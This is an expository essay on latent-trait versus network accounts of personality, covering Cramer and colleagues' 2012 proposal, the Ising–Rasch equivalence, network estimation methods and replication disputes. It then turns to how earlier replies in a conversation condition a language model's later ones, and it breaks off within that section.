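# Network models of personality applied to language model behavior

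## Two accounts of what a personality trait is

Personality psychology studies lasting differences in how people think, feel and behave. Its main unit is the trait, a broad tendency such as extraversion. A person high in extraversion probably likes parties, talks easily to strangers and gets bored alone, and anyone who does one of these things is more likely than average to do the others. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires, in which people rate how well short statements, or items, such as "I like to go to parties" describe them. Across many respondents, the items fall into groups, and the ratings within each group rise and fall together. The most widely used scheme, the five-factor model, sorts items into neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

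Few psychologists doubt that these groups of behaviors exist, but they disagree about what produces them. In the older and still dominant account, an unobserved property of the person causes all the behaviors in a group. In the network account, which a largely Dutch team proposed in 2012, the behaviors sustain one another and no such property causes them.

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After one behavior appears in a conversation with a language model, related behaviors can become more likely, and the same disagreement can arise over why. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the network theory on a language model, so the evidence has to come from studies with other aims.

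### The trait as a hidden cause

A latent trait is an unobserved variable that supposedly causes a set of behaviors or questionnaire answers. It is usually compared to temperature. Ten thermometers in a room rise and fall together because the air acts on all of them. They don't affect each other, so warming one by hand leaves the other nine readings unchanged. If extraversion works like temperature, people who agree with one of the statements "I like to go to parties" and "I like people" tend to agree with the other because their level of extraversion influences both answers.

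Behind the comparison lies a statistical assumption, local independence: among people with exactly the same level of the latent trait, answers to different items are unrelated. With θ for the trait level and x₁ to xₙ for the answers,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n \mid \theta) = P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta)\cdots P(x_n \mid \theta).$$

A made-up population shows how a trait can produce correlations between behaviors. Half the people are high in extraversion and half are low. In the high half, 80 percent like parties and 80 percent talk to strangers, while in the low half both figures are 20 percent. Within each half, the two habits are unrelated. In the whole population, 34 percent do both, compared with the 25 percent expected if the habits were unrelated there too. Learning that somebody likes parties therefore raises the probability that they talk to strangers from 50 to 68 percent.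 But if a person is known to be high in extraversion, the probability is 80 percent whether or not they like parties. Statisticians call this screening off, which means that one behavior stops being informative about another once a third variable, here the trait, is known.

Factor analysis, the standard tool of the field, applies the same idea to graded answers. It treats each answer as the trait level multiplied by a number specific to the item (its loading), plus noise that affects only that item. When all the variables are standardized, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.42. *The Dialectical Relationship Between Burnout and Work Engagement*, a study of exhaustion at work, points out that the items in such models are exchangeable. Dropping one item makes the measurement less precise but does not change which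 trait is measured.

### The trait as a summary

Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, rejected the view that personality items measure an underlying trait that causes people's responses to them. They illustrated their alternative in the subtitle, "You Can't Like Parties if You Don't Like People." A person who dislikes people will dislike parties because parties are full of people, without an underlying trait having to cause both attitudes.

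In the network theory, a component is a single thought, feeling or behavior that has its own causes and effects. Liking parties is a component because a humiliating evening or a new baby can change it without directly changing how much the person likes conversation. Two questionnaire items that merely reword each other would presumably count as one component, because nothing could change one without changing the other. A personality network is a set of components joined by direct dependencies. The connection strength of each dependency is how much one component's activity changes another's probability.

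Cramer and colleagues allowed for causal, homeostatic and logical dependencies. Going to parties can cause someone to meet people they like, which is a causal dependency. In a homeostatic dependency, components regulate each other around some level. For example, an evening of company tires a person, so they stay at home, and after a quiet weekend they want company again. A logical dependency lies in the content of the components, as with liking parties and liking people. Unlike the other two, it needs no process that unfolds over time. Someone who cared only about giving consistent answers to a questionnaire would produce it too.

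The 2012 article compares extraversion to a flock of birds. The flock is real and has a shape and a direction, all of which result from each bird adjusting to its neighbors. Explaining the flock by a latent trait would be like adding an invisible bird that all the others follow. On this account, the word "extraversion" summarizes how active the components in a cluster are on average, and this average does not cause their activity. The summary is still useful, because knowing the average tells an employer or a doctor a good deal about what a person will probably do.

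The theory also needs to explain why personality is stable, which the latent-trait view does by assuming a stable trait. The word "equilibrium" in the paper's title refers to its explanation. An equilibrium is a pattern of activity to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Someone who likes people, accepts invitations and has many friends will keep getting invitations, and a week of flu changes little. The stable pattern therefore belongs to the person and the environment together, and a large enough change in the environment, such as a move to a country whose language the person does not speak, could shift the system into a different pattern. Cramer and colleagues used the same reasoning to distinguish a state, which is how somebody is at the moment, from a trait, which is the pattern they keep returning to.

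Components also differ in how central they are, meaning how many connections they have and how strong those connections are. If liking people is central, a change in it should affect party-going, small talk and choice of job. A change in a peripheral taste, such as a taste for loud music, should have little effect on other components. The closest equivalent among thermometers is that some are more accurate than others.

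The two accounts differ most over what happens when someone changes one component directly. Suppose a friend persuades a shy student to start enjoying parties, without directly affecting anything else. If a latent trait causes the student's other habits, they stay the same. If the habits form a network, some of the others should change too, starting with those most closely connected to enjoying parties. This is hard to test on people because almost any way of persuading a shy student affects several things at once.

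### Where the network view came from

Both halves of the theory had forerunners. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that trait scores rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a given situation, and personality researchers spent years debating whether traits explained much. In 1995 he and Yuichi Shoda proposed that what stays stable in a person is a pattern of if-then responses. For example, two boys may be equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive when other children tease him and the other when an adult warns him. Mischel and Shoda explained such patterns with something close to a personality network that includes the environment, in which situations activate thoughts and feelings that then activate or inhibit one another.

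The other forerunner concerned intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists had long attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the pattern could arise without one. In their mutualism model, adapted from ecological models of species that help each other, each ability grows toward its own limit, and growth in one ability speeds growth in others. For example, a larger vocabulary helps people read, and reading expands their vocabulary. Even if the limits are unrelated across people, the abilities end up positively correlated. Briganti (2024), in *Network analysis*, traces the idea's spread to personality in 2012, mental disorders in 2013 and attitudes in 2016.

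Network theorists disagree about how real a trait is. *Psychological Network of Stress, Coping and Social Support in an Aboriginal Population* treats "depression" as only a label for a system in which, for instance, bad sleep causes fatigue, fatigue causes low mood and low mood causes bad sleep. That view seems too strong for personality, because a system can have properties as a whole, just as a flock of birds can be tightly or loosely coordinated.

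Mischel and Shoda described processes within a person, whereas questionnaire data mostly record differences between people, and the patterns can differ. For example, people who exercise a lot have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, but everyone's heart rate rises during exercise. In *Personality dynamics*, a review of research that measures the same individuals many times, Wu and Hu (2023) urge researchers to distinguish structure within persons from structure between persons. The network theory is about processes within a person, but much of the evidence for it came from comparing many people at a single time.

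### What 500 students' answers show

That holds for the main illustration in the 2012 article. Cramer and colleagues took 500 students' answers to the 240 items of the NEO-PI-R, a long questionnaire for the five-factor model, and drew them as a graph with items as points and correlations as lines. They also fitted a strict five-factor model to the same answers. In this model, each item reflects exactly one of the five traits, and the items are independent of one another once the traits are held fixed (local independence).

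The model fit poorly, with a chi-square of 60,839 on 28,430 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the 28,920 variances and covariances of the answers to 240 items, minus the model's 490 parameters: a loading and a noise term for each item, plus ten correlations among the five traits. If the strict model were true and the sample large enough, chi-square should be within a few hundred of the degrees of freedom, but it was more than twice as large.

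So the items are related in ways that five traits, each with its own items, do not account for. This counts against the simplest thermometer picture, but less against latent traits in general. An item about enjoying lively company may reflect agreeableness as well as extraversion, and two items may share a word or a narrower sub-trait. Any of these would violate the strict model, but all are compatible with latent traits. The statistic also tends to run too high when a questionnaire has many items and few respondents, and here there were barely two students per item. Another common index, the root mean square error of approximation, adjusts the misfit for the degrees of freedom and the sample size. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 0.048, just under the 0.05 that researchers customarily accept as a close fit. The same model can thus appear to fit the same answers badly or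 well, depending on the index. The misfit is also not evidence that a personality network would have fit better, since Cramer and colleagues did not put one through a comparable test.

A second Dutch study from the same year shows how closely the two descriptions can agree. In *The Network Structure of Human Personality According to the NEO-PI-R*, Goekoop, Goekoop and Scholte (2012) gave the same questionnaire to 434 psychology students. They turned the correlations into a graph and used an algorithm to find clusters of densely connected items. At the item level, it found six clusters, whose membership matched the standard five factors 80 percent of the time. For the questionnaire's 30 facets, which are sub-traits of eight items each, the match with five factors drawn from the students' own data was 96.2 percent. On this small sample, an ordinary exploratory factor analysis of the single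 items produced ten factors that looked nothing like the usual five.

The agreement is less impressive than the percentages suggest. Goekoop and colleagues removed the weakest lines from the graph one at a time, reran the clustering after each removal, and kept the version that agreed best with the factors, so the figures are the best of 420 attempts for the facets and 28,560 for the items. Both methods also start from the same correlations, so they are mostly two descriptions of the same data. Goekoop and colleagues suggest that the lines in their "Personality Web" may be routes that people take as their personality develops. Answers from a single occasion can't support that, because a line between two items doesn't show which changed first, or whether either changed the other. However, the facets did not show up as a separate level between items and clusters, which fits the network view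 rather well.

### Objections from 2012, and the reply

*Fundamental Questions in Personality*, a commentary by Wilt, Condon and colleagues printed with the article, agreed that psychologists should not treat a statistical factor as a thing inside people. Its main objection was that Cramer and colleagues had gone straight from genes to items and left out the biology in between. Hans Eysenck, Jeffrey Gray and others had proposed brain systems, such as those for sensitivity to reward or threat, that would affect many feelings and behaviors at once. Wilt and colleagues also pointed to regular differences in temperament among very young children and among animals. Neither group has much of an adult's network of beliefs about parties and people, so a shared biological cause seems the more natural explanation for those differences.

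This objection is serious, but it supports the traditional view less than it may appear to. A brain system for reward need not correspond to extraversion as questionnaires define it. It could influence some components of extraversion and some of openness, and those components could still affect each other. There would then be common causes at one level and direct dependencies at another. *The Multilayer Network Approach in the Study of Personality Neuroscience* develops roughly this proposal, with neural and behavioral elements forming layers of a single structure that has connections within and between layers. Such a model is hard to refute because it can accommodate nearly any finding.

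Wilt and colleagues also objected that the theory leaves out motivation. In their view, personality covers what people want as well as what they feel, do and think, and questionnaire items often mix these. "I feel anxious" is mainly about a feeling, while "I feel anxious when interacting with other people" adds a situation and a kind of behavior. This mixing is awkward for a theory that requires each component to have its own causes and effects. Two items that both mention other people may correlate because their wording overlaps, and a graph of the correlations will show this as a dependency between two components.

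Denissen, Wood and Penke (2012) addressed a related gap in *Passing to the functionalists instead of passing them by*. They welcomed the attempt to do without latent factors but objected that the network's components differ only in how central they are. They argued that a realistic model has to include needs and comparators, which organize the other components. A comparator works like a thermostat. It detects a difference between a person's situation and what the person needs, and triggers behavior that reduces the difference. For example, phoning a friend, going to a party and chatting with a neighbor all serve a need for company, so people with a strong need will do more of all three. Yet on a given evening, the phone call may make the party less likely because it has already met the need. A personality network with only positive connections between the three habits would wrongly predict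 that the call makes the party more likely. A need is also a common cause of the behaviors that serve it, though on a smaller scale than a Big Five trait, so accepting this proposal means partly giving up the theory's original rejection of common causes.

Cramer, Van der Sluis and colleagues replied in *Measurable Like Temperature or Mereological Like Flocking?*. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and the title refers to two accounts of a trait. A trait may be like temperature, which is separate from thermometers and causes their readings, or like a flock, which is made up of its birds and cannot cause them to be there. The reply deals mainly with commentators who rejected the central claim outright, which neither Wilt's group nor Denissen's did.

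Wilt and colleagues also complained that nobody yet had the statistical tools to test a personality network quantitatively. That complaint is now partly out of date. Three years later, *State of the Art Personality Research* (Costantini et al., 2015) reviewed ways to build personality networks from ordinary data, measure how central each component is, and simulate the resulting network. Briganti lists further methods for single and repeated surveys. These tools estimate a personality network on the assumption that one exists. They do not settle whether a latent trait would explain the data equally well, because the two kinds of model can imply the same correlations.

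### Language models in brief

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its input is the context, the text that precedes the next token (usually a word or part of one). From the context and the weights, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the computation again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. The input for each step therefore includes the model's own earlier words as well as the user's messages.

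A language model keeps no memory of other conversations, unless the product around it stores notes and inserts them into the context. An earlier answer can therefore affect a later one in the same conversation, but not in a separate conversation without such notes. Researchers can prevent one answer from affecting another by asking each question in a new conversation. They cannot do this with human respondents, because they cannot make a person forget one item before reading the next.

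In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text by many different people, so it can continue text in many voices. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it responds by default as one character, a helpful and polite assistant. Anything that stays stable in that character across conversations has to come from the weights or from standing instructions that the developer places in every context.

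Both further training and changes in context can shift a language model's questionnaire scores. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports trait shifts after further pretraining on different kinds of text, and the shifts did not simply copy the style of the text. The scientific and mathematical material had the highest share of commands, nearly double that of the other domains, but the model trained on it did not score high in extraversion compared with the original. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that measured traits varied considerably with the input and the way questions were asked, and concluded that human personality theory does not suit language models. That conclusion applies better to the theory of stable latent traits than to other human theories. Mischel and Shoda would have expected traits to change with their surroundings,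 as would Cramer and colleagues, but such changes are a problem for a questionnaire built on stable latent traits.

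## How linked behaviors can look like a trait, and why correlations cannot tell

Cramer and colleagues argued in words that behaviors which sustain one another would look like the effects of a trait. A small calculation supports their argument, but it also shows that a latent trait could produce exactly the same data, so the resemblance doesn't favor either explanation.

### A model of three habits

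Network theorists usually describe on/off components with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. In a magnet, each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbors. In a personality network, each component tends to become active when its neighbors are active. Every component has a threshold, a number that sets how readily it becomes active by itself, and every connection has a strength. The threshold plus the strengths of the connections to active neighbors gives a total, A, and the component is active with probability

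$$P(\text{active}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A}}.$$

A total of 0 makes the component active half the time. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

An example network has three habits: going to parties, talking to strangers and inviting people home. Each habit has a threshold of −1, and every pair is connected with the same strength. At strength 0, each habit is active 27 percent of the time regardless of the other two, and a person has 0.81 active habits on average. At strength 1, a habit still has a 27 percent chance of being active when both of the others are inactive, but this rises to 50 percent when one of them is active and 73 percent when both are.

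Since each habit's chance depends on the others, finding the average takes another step. Imagine that a person's habits change one at a time, each according to the current state of the other two. If every connection is equally strong in both directions, the long-run frequency of a pattern x with S active habits is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(bS + w\,\frac{S(S-1)}{2}\right),$$

where b is the threshold, w is the connection strength, S(S−1)/2 counts the pairs in which both habits are active, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

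With b = −1 and w = 1, the pattern with no active habits has a value of 1 before division by Z. The three patterns with one active habit each have a value of e⁻¹, or 0.37. The three patterns with two active habits have the same value, because the active pair adds 1 to −2. When all three habits are active, the three pairs add 3 to −3, so the value is 1 again. The eight values add up to Z, which is 4.21, so a person spends 24 percent of the time with no active habits and 24 percent with all three. The average number of active habits is 1.5, and the correlation between any two habits is 0.30.

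| Threshold | Connection strength | Average number active | All off | All on | Correlation between two habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.81 | 39% | 2% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.50 | 24% | 24% | 0.30 |
| −1 | 2 | 2.67 | 4% | 80% | 0.44 |
| −3 | 3 | 1.50 | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0.83 |

Everyone in each row has the same threshold and connection strength. If a psychologist surveyed a thousand people from the second row on a single day, some would have three active habits and others none, and every pair of habits would be positively correlated. These people are identical and were only surveyed at different moments in their habits' fluctuations, but the psychologist would naturally conclude that they differ in extraversion.

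### Stable states

A second survey, taken long enough after the first, would reveal the mistake. People from the second row move between patterns fairly quickly, so their scores on the two surveys would be unrelated. Real trait scores are much more stable over time.

The last row of the table comes closer. With a threshold of −3 and a strength of 3, a habit has only a 5 percent chance of being active when the other two are inactive, and a 95 percent chance when both are active. Mixed patterns are rare, and the person is nearly always fully sociable or fully withdrawn. If each step redraws one habit picked at random, moving from all off to all on takes about 72 steps on average, compared with 21 in the second row. Both extremes are weak equilibria. If a person with three active habits loses one, they return to three before reaching zero about two times in three. Three components can't hold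 a pattern for very long, but the waiting time grows steeply with the number of components, so a personality network with dozens of strongly connected components could stay in one pattern for years.

The theory can therefore explain in two ways why one person is more extraverted than another. They may have identical personality networks that have settled into different patterns, or their networks may differ. In 2012, Cramer and colleagues used three simulated people to illustrate lasting differences between individuals. The first three rows of the table can serve as three such people. They share a threshold but have connection strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and they would score progressively higher for extraversion on a questionnaire. If the first person goes to a party, their other habits don't change. The third almost always has company because each habit keeps reviving the others.

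If people differ in connection strength, then connection strength is a stable, unobserved property that affects all three habits. This is a problem for the network theory because such a property is rather like a latent trait, although it acts on the links between behaviors. In a population made up equally of the three people, the correlation between two habits is 0.43, and part of it comes from differences in connection strength. The theory avoids this problem only if people differ instead in the patterns they have settled into, or if their differences are spread over many separate thresholds and connections.

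Whether stronger connections make people more active depends on how the model treats an inactive neighbor. Psychologists commonly write on and off as 1 and 0, so an inactive neighbor has no influence. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) uses +1 and −1, as physicists do, so an inactive neighbor pushes a component down as hard as an active one pushes it up. Any model in one notation can be rewritten in the other, but the numbers change. In the +1 and −1 notation, the second and last rows of the table both have a threshold of 0, and their strengths are 0.25 and 0.75. The greater strength leaves the average at 1.5 but moves people toward the extremes. In psychological terms, the choice of notation is about whether skipping parties actively discourages somebody from talking to strangers or merely fails to encourage them. The verbal theory does not specify which,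 so "stronger connections" is not yet a definite prediction about behavior.

### The same data from a latent trait

The second row of the table also describes people whose habits do not affect each other at all. In the formula for P(x), the connections enter only through the number of active pairs, and multiplying this out gives

$$bS + w\,\frac{S(S-1)}{2} = \left(b-\frac{w}{2}\right)S + \frac{w}{2}S^2.$$

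The term with S is harmless, since it is a sum of separate contributions from each habit. Only the square ties the habits together. The mathematician Mark Kac noticed that an integral over a bell curve can replace the exponential of a square. With φ(θ) for the standard normal curve,

$$e^{wS^2/2} = \int e^{\sqrt{w}\,S\,\theta}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The square has gone, at the price of a new variable θ. For a threshold of −1 and a strength of 1, the probability of a pattern becomes

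$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\int \varphi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{3} e^{x_i(\theta-1.5)}\,d\theta,$$

where xᵢ is 1 if habit i is active and 0 if it isn't. Inside the integral there is one factor per habit and nothing that connects them. For any fixed θ, the habits are therefore independent, and each is active with probability 1/(1+e^−(θ−1.5)). That is local independence, with θ as the latent trait. The formula is also that of the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the item. Here every habit has a difficulty of 1.5.

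The two descriptions give every pattern the same probability, so they also give the same averages, the same correlations and the same value for anything else that can be computed from a single survey, however many people take part. Kruis and Maris prove this for a personality network in which all connections are equally strong, and then for the Ising model in general. They note that people in quite different fields have rediscovered Kac's step several times. In physics, *Ising distribution as a latent variable model* (Wohrer, 2018) discusses the same correspondence, and *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman and colleagues, 2018) explains it for psychologists.

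Working backward through the formula shows that θ can be computed from the habits themselves, by counting a person's active habits and adding a random number from a standard normal distribution. Once this noisy count is known, one habit carries no further information about another. So even if a variable screens off behaviors from one another, it may be a by-product of those behaviors rather than something that came before them.

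Kruis and Maris conclude in favor of the network view. They consider latent-trait models of depression implausible as theories because these models assume that sleep problems, loss of energy and poor concentration do not affect each other. The equivalence would explain why such models have nevertheless fitted data well for decades. That seems right, but a latent trait can equally explain why a personality network fits well, so good fit supports neither view.

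### Where the equivalence stops

When connections differ in strength or some are missing, the latent description may need more than one trait. Kruis and Maris rewrite the table of connection strengths as a set of independent dimensions, each of which becomes a latent trait, and there can be nearly as many dimensions as components. For example, if going to parties leads to talking with strangers, and talking with strangers leads to invitations home, but parties and invitations have no direct link, these three habits already require two latent traits. Three habits that all discourage one another, as different ways of getting company might, also require two. A latent model with almost as many traits as behaviors fits the data perfectly well, but it no longer describes what personality psychologists mean by extraversion.

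A single common cause is a stricter hypothesis, and data can count against it. *Network Psychometrics* explains that a common cause leaves every two of its effects associated, however many of the other effects are held constant, so a graph of the remaining associations should have a line between every two items. In the example with three equally connected habits, which one latent trait could have produced, the correlation between parties and strangers is 0.30 overall and still 0.23 among people who all invite guests home. In the chain, holding the middle habit constant removes the association between the two outer ones. One trait could produce that result only if it had no effect on one of the outer habits or if the trait's level could be determined exactly from the middle habit.

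Van Bork and colleagues (2021) turned similar reasoning into a statistical test in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*. If one factor causes all the answers, holding the other items constant should weaken each correlation without changing its sign. A sparse personality network, in which many connections are missing, can break this rule, so researchers with enough data can tell it from a single trait. But no survey can tell a personality network from a latent model that can include any number of traits.

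### Selection as a further explanation

Kruis and Maris add an explanation that involves neither a trait nor direct links. The behaviors may be unrelated in the population but correlated in the sample because of how people are sampled. Suppose each of the three habits is active in 27 percent of people, independently of the others. A survey recruits everyone who has all three habits, 13.5 percent of those who have two, and 5 percent of those who have one or none, perhaps because it advertises at social events. Its participants' habits will match the second row of the table, including the correlation of 0.30.

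Recruitment is unlikely to match the formula exactly, but selection effects are still a real concern because many personality studies rely on psychology students. Kruis and Maris use managers as their example. Suppose managers agree with certain questionnaire items more often than other people with the same trait score. In the latent-trait reading, those items are biased and make the measurement worse. In the direct-link reading, the personality network may lack a component. But if companies choose managers partly for their personality, the items measure what companies look for, and a psychologist who deleted them as faulty would lose the most informative part of the questionnaire.

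### Changing one behavior

All three explanations predict that people who go to parties are more likely than average to talk to strangers. In the second row of the table, 50 percent of all people talk to strangers, compared with 65 percent of party-goers. Their predictions differ when an experimenter makes someone go to parties.

Under the direct-link account, forcing the party habit on adds 1 to the total A of each of the other two habits, just as it would if the person had chosen to go to parties. Those two habits also make each other more likely, and each settles at being active 65 percent of the time. Under the common-cause account, forcing the party habit on does not change the trait, so the others stay at 50 percent. They also stay at 50 percent if selection produced the correlation, because sending people to parties after they have been recruited for the survey can't change how they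 were recruited.

An experiment with about 170 people in each of two groups would detect a difference between 50 and 65 percent four times out of five at the usual significance level. Changing one habit and nothing else is harder, as with the shy student. If persuading the student to go to parties also raises the student's confidence, the other habits might reach 65 percent even though going to parties has no effect on them. This is much less of a problem with language models, because a researcher can write a behavior directly into the context.

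Direct links also take time to work, so an experimenter who checks the other habits immediately will find them at 50 percent under either account. A negative result in one direction also proves little, since going to parties might lead to talking with strangers even if talking with strangers doesn't lead to parties. Suppose two sticks on a toy always move together. If pulling the left stick doesn't move the right one, pulling the right stick may still move the left. A hidden mechanism becomes the obvious explanation only when pulling either stick leaves the other still.

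The experiment cannot rule out a mixture of the accounts. Going to parties might make a person more outgoing in general, and so more likely to talk to strangers. Forcing the party habit would then increase the other habits, as the direct-link account predicts, even though the whole effect comes through something like a trait. To distinguish this from direct links, an experimenter would have to hold the person's general outgoingness fixed while changing the party habit, or at least show that the change affects only some of the other habits that the trait influences.

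### Estimating a personality network

Since experiments like this are rare, researchers mostly try to recover personality networks from questionnaires. The simplest method is to draw a line between each pair of items that correlate, as Cramer and colleagues did with their students' answers. This gives too many lines, because two items can correlate just because both are connected to a third. Researchers therefore usually use partial correlations, which measure how closely two items are related when all the other items are held constant.

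If three items have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a single latent trait, the first two correlate at 0.42. Holding the third constant lowers this to 0.35, because the third item is an imperfect measure of the trait and removes only part of its influence. If the items instead formed a chain with the third in the middle, the partial correlation would be zero. A partial correlation of zero is therefore evidence against a single trait, but a nonzero one could come from either a trait or direct links between the items.

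Connections estimated from real data are never exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for deleting lines. Significance tests are one option, but the result depends on an arbitrary cutoff, and correcting for the large number of tests makes it easy to miss real connections. The more common solution is regularization, which finds connections that predict the data well while penalizing their total strength. Connections that improve prediction too little to offset the penalty are set to exactly zero. This technique is called the LASSO, and an adaptive version puts a heavier penalty on the connections that look weakest. For on/off components, a similar procedure predicts each component from all the others with a penalized logistic regression, which has the same formula as the Ising model.

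Costantini and colleagues demonstrated the steps on the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire that measures six broad traits, one of which, honesty-humility, has no counterpart in the five-factor model. The 964 participants were mostly women and had an average age of 21. The researchers averaged the items into 24 facets, which form 276 possible pairs, and the adaptive LASSO kept connections for half of them, 138. Of these connections, 98 were positive and 40 negative. The positive ones were stronger on average, at 0.11 against 0.07 in absolute size.

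An ordinary partial correlation from a sample of this size has a standard error of about 0.03, so the average negative connection is only about two standard errors from zero. This comparison is rough because the penalty also shrinks the connections it keeps. Costantini and colleagues write that in their experience false positives are extremely rare with this method, and they cite a mathematical result that the LASSO will find the true personality network if that network is sparse and there is enough data. But whether the data come from a sparse network is the point in dispute. If six latent traits produced the answers, the penalty would still delete weak connections and return a sparse graph. The 138 missing lines are therefore poor evidence of direct links.

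Exploratory graph analysis, which Golino and Epskamp introduced in 2017, estimates a graph of penalized partial correlations and applies a clustering algorithm to find groups of densely connected items. The number of groups is the estimate of how many dimensions the questionnaire has. Golino and Epskamp tested the method on data simulated from latent traits, and it did well even when the traits were strongly correlated and older methods struggled. Clusters in a graph are therefore a good guide to the number of latent traits, so finding five clusters of personality items is hardly evidence against there being five traits.

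### Whether the estimates can be trusted

Critics have asked whether these methods would find the same connections in a second sample. The main dispute concerned symptoms of mental disorders. Forbes and colleagues (2017) estimated networks of depression and anxiety symptoms in two large national surveys, one American and one Australian. In *Evidence That Psychopathology Symptom Networks Have Limited Replicability*, they concluded that many details differed, such as which connections were present and which symptoms were most central.

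Borsboom and colleagues, including Cramer, replied the same year in *False Alarm?*. They reanalyzed both surveys, found an error in one of Forbes and colleagues' methods, and reported that the estimated networks were very similar across the two countries. They also pointed out that interviewers skipped most of the questions about a disorder if a person denied its main symptoms, and that the data recorded the skipped symptoms as absent. This creates associations that have nothing to do with how symptoms affect each other. Forbes and colleagues answered that overall similarity was irrelevant because researchers draw conclusions from individual connections and from the ranking of symptoms, both of which still varied.

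Both sides seem to be right about different quantities. When two graphs each contain over a hundred connections, the strong ones can match closely while weak ones appear in only one graph. A large sample is probably enough to tell whether anxiety items form a cluster, but deciding whether worry is directly connected to poor sleep requires much more caution. The early personality studies were in a far worse position than either survey, with 57 pairs of items for every student in Cramer and colleagues' sample.

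A more basic objection is that the graphs only describe associations, even when they replicate perfectly. Costantini and colleagues acknowledge that a connection may reflect a direct causal effect, an effect in both directions, an overlap in the meaning of two items, or a latent variable that the analysis left out. Some methods estimate the direction of each effect, but they usually assume that no chain of effects leads back to its starting point. That assumption is incompatible with a theory in which behaviors sustain one another.

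Centrality has the same weakness, because an item can be central without influencing the others. The three items with loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 do not affect each other, yet adding up each item's partial correlations gives centralities of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.44, in the same order as the loadings. The most central item is only the best measure of the trait. Network theory would make it a good target for treatment, because it takes central components to be influential, but changing it would not change the other two.

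### Genes as a substitute for an experiment

Because experimenting on people is difficult, researchers can use genetic variants instead. A person receives them at conception, largely at random given the parents' genes, and no later behavior can change them. In principle, their effects are also more specific than those of a persuasive friend. If a variant influences extraversion as a latent trait, it should affect every item in proportion to its loading. A variant that raises the trait by 0.1 standard deviations would raise an item with a loading of 0.7 by 0.07, and one with a loading of 0.6 by 0.06. The total score should show the effect most clearly, because the noise in each item averages out when the items are added up.

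In the network account, a variant can act on a single component. Suppose a variant raises the threshold for going to parties from −1 to −0.5 in the second row of the table. The share of people who go to parties rises from 50 to 62 percent, while the share who talk to strangers or invite people home rises only to 54 percent from the same starting point. Researchers would detect the effect most easily in the party item, might miss it in the total score, and would need a very large sample to detect it in the neighboring items.

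One analysis of 1,625 people compared the two predictions for seven genetic variants. None of the variants had a significant effect on the trait score, but three had significant effects on single items. The network account predicts this pattern, but the result is weak support for it. A study of this size would detect a variant that explained 0.1% of the variation in a trait only about one time in four, and most variants that influence personality explain less. The three positive results also depend on how strictly the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Without correction, testing seven variants against a dozen items would produce about four significant results by chance. Nobody appears to have replicated the three associations.

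Even a replicated effect on one item would not rule out a latent trait, because latent-trait models allow each item to have its own causes besides the trait, and a variant that affects only the party item could be one of them. The network account also predicts that the effect will spread, which would be harder to explain with a latent trait. A variant that makes people go to more parties should also, through the parties, make them talk to more strangers, and it should affect strongly connected habits more than weakly connected ones. Testing this would take a variant with a reliable effect on one component and a sample large enough to measure changes of a few percentage points, or much less, in the others.

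## How an earlier act in a conversation affects a later one in a language model

Changing one behavior while keeping everything else the same is hard with people but easy with a language model. A researcher can insert a warm or rude reply into a conversation as if the model had written it, run the model from that point many times, and count how often its next reply is warm.

This works because everything the model writes joins its context. If c stands for whatever else the context contains, such as the user's messages, the probability of three successive acts is

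$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3\mid c)=P(x_1\mid c)\,P(x_2\mid c,x_1)\,P(x_3\mid c,x_1,x_2).$$

The joint probability of several acts can be written as a product of factors, each the probability of one act given the acts before it. The rules of probability allow the acts to be taken in any order, so for a person's habits the order is only a matter of notation. A language model actually computes each factor, in the order the acts occur in the conversation.

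### Forward influence, lasting acts and forced text

A language model's reply on turn 5 cannot change its reply on turn 2. Its acts therefore lack the two-way links of the personality networks in the previous section, where going to parties and talking to strangers supported each other at the same time and with the same strength. If apologies make reassurance more likely and reassurance makes apologies more likely, the loop takes at least three turns, such as an apology, then reassurance, then another apology. The two effects can differ in strength, and a researcher can measure each separately by changing which act comes first. Part of the loop may run through the user, who thanks the model for a kind reply and gets a kinder one back. To exclude that route, the researcher has to write the user's messages in advance.

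Past acts also stay in the context. In the Ising model, a habit that switches off no longer has any influence. But if a language model is rude on turn 2 and polite on turn 3, the context on turn 4 contains both replies. Because this record only grows, a conversation can't reach equilibrium by returning to an earlier state. At most, the probability of a behavior can return to its earlier level. An act may still lose influence over time, because training may have made the model depend more on recent text, and some products cut or summarize old turns when the conversation gets long.

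A language model takes in tokens but no information about where they came from. The text and the weights completely determine its internal activity, so a reply that a researcher typed into the model's turn leads to the same probabilities as the same reply generated by the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot could first write the object down in hidden notes, but those notes would also be part of the context. Many current chatbots write such notes before answering, so a fair comparison between a typed reply and a generated one has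 to treat the notes the same way in both cases.

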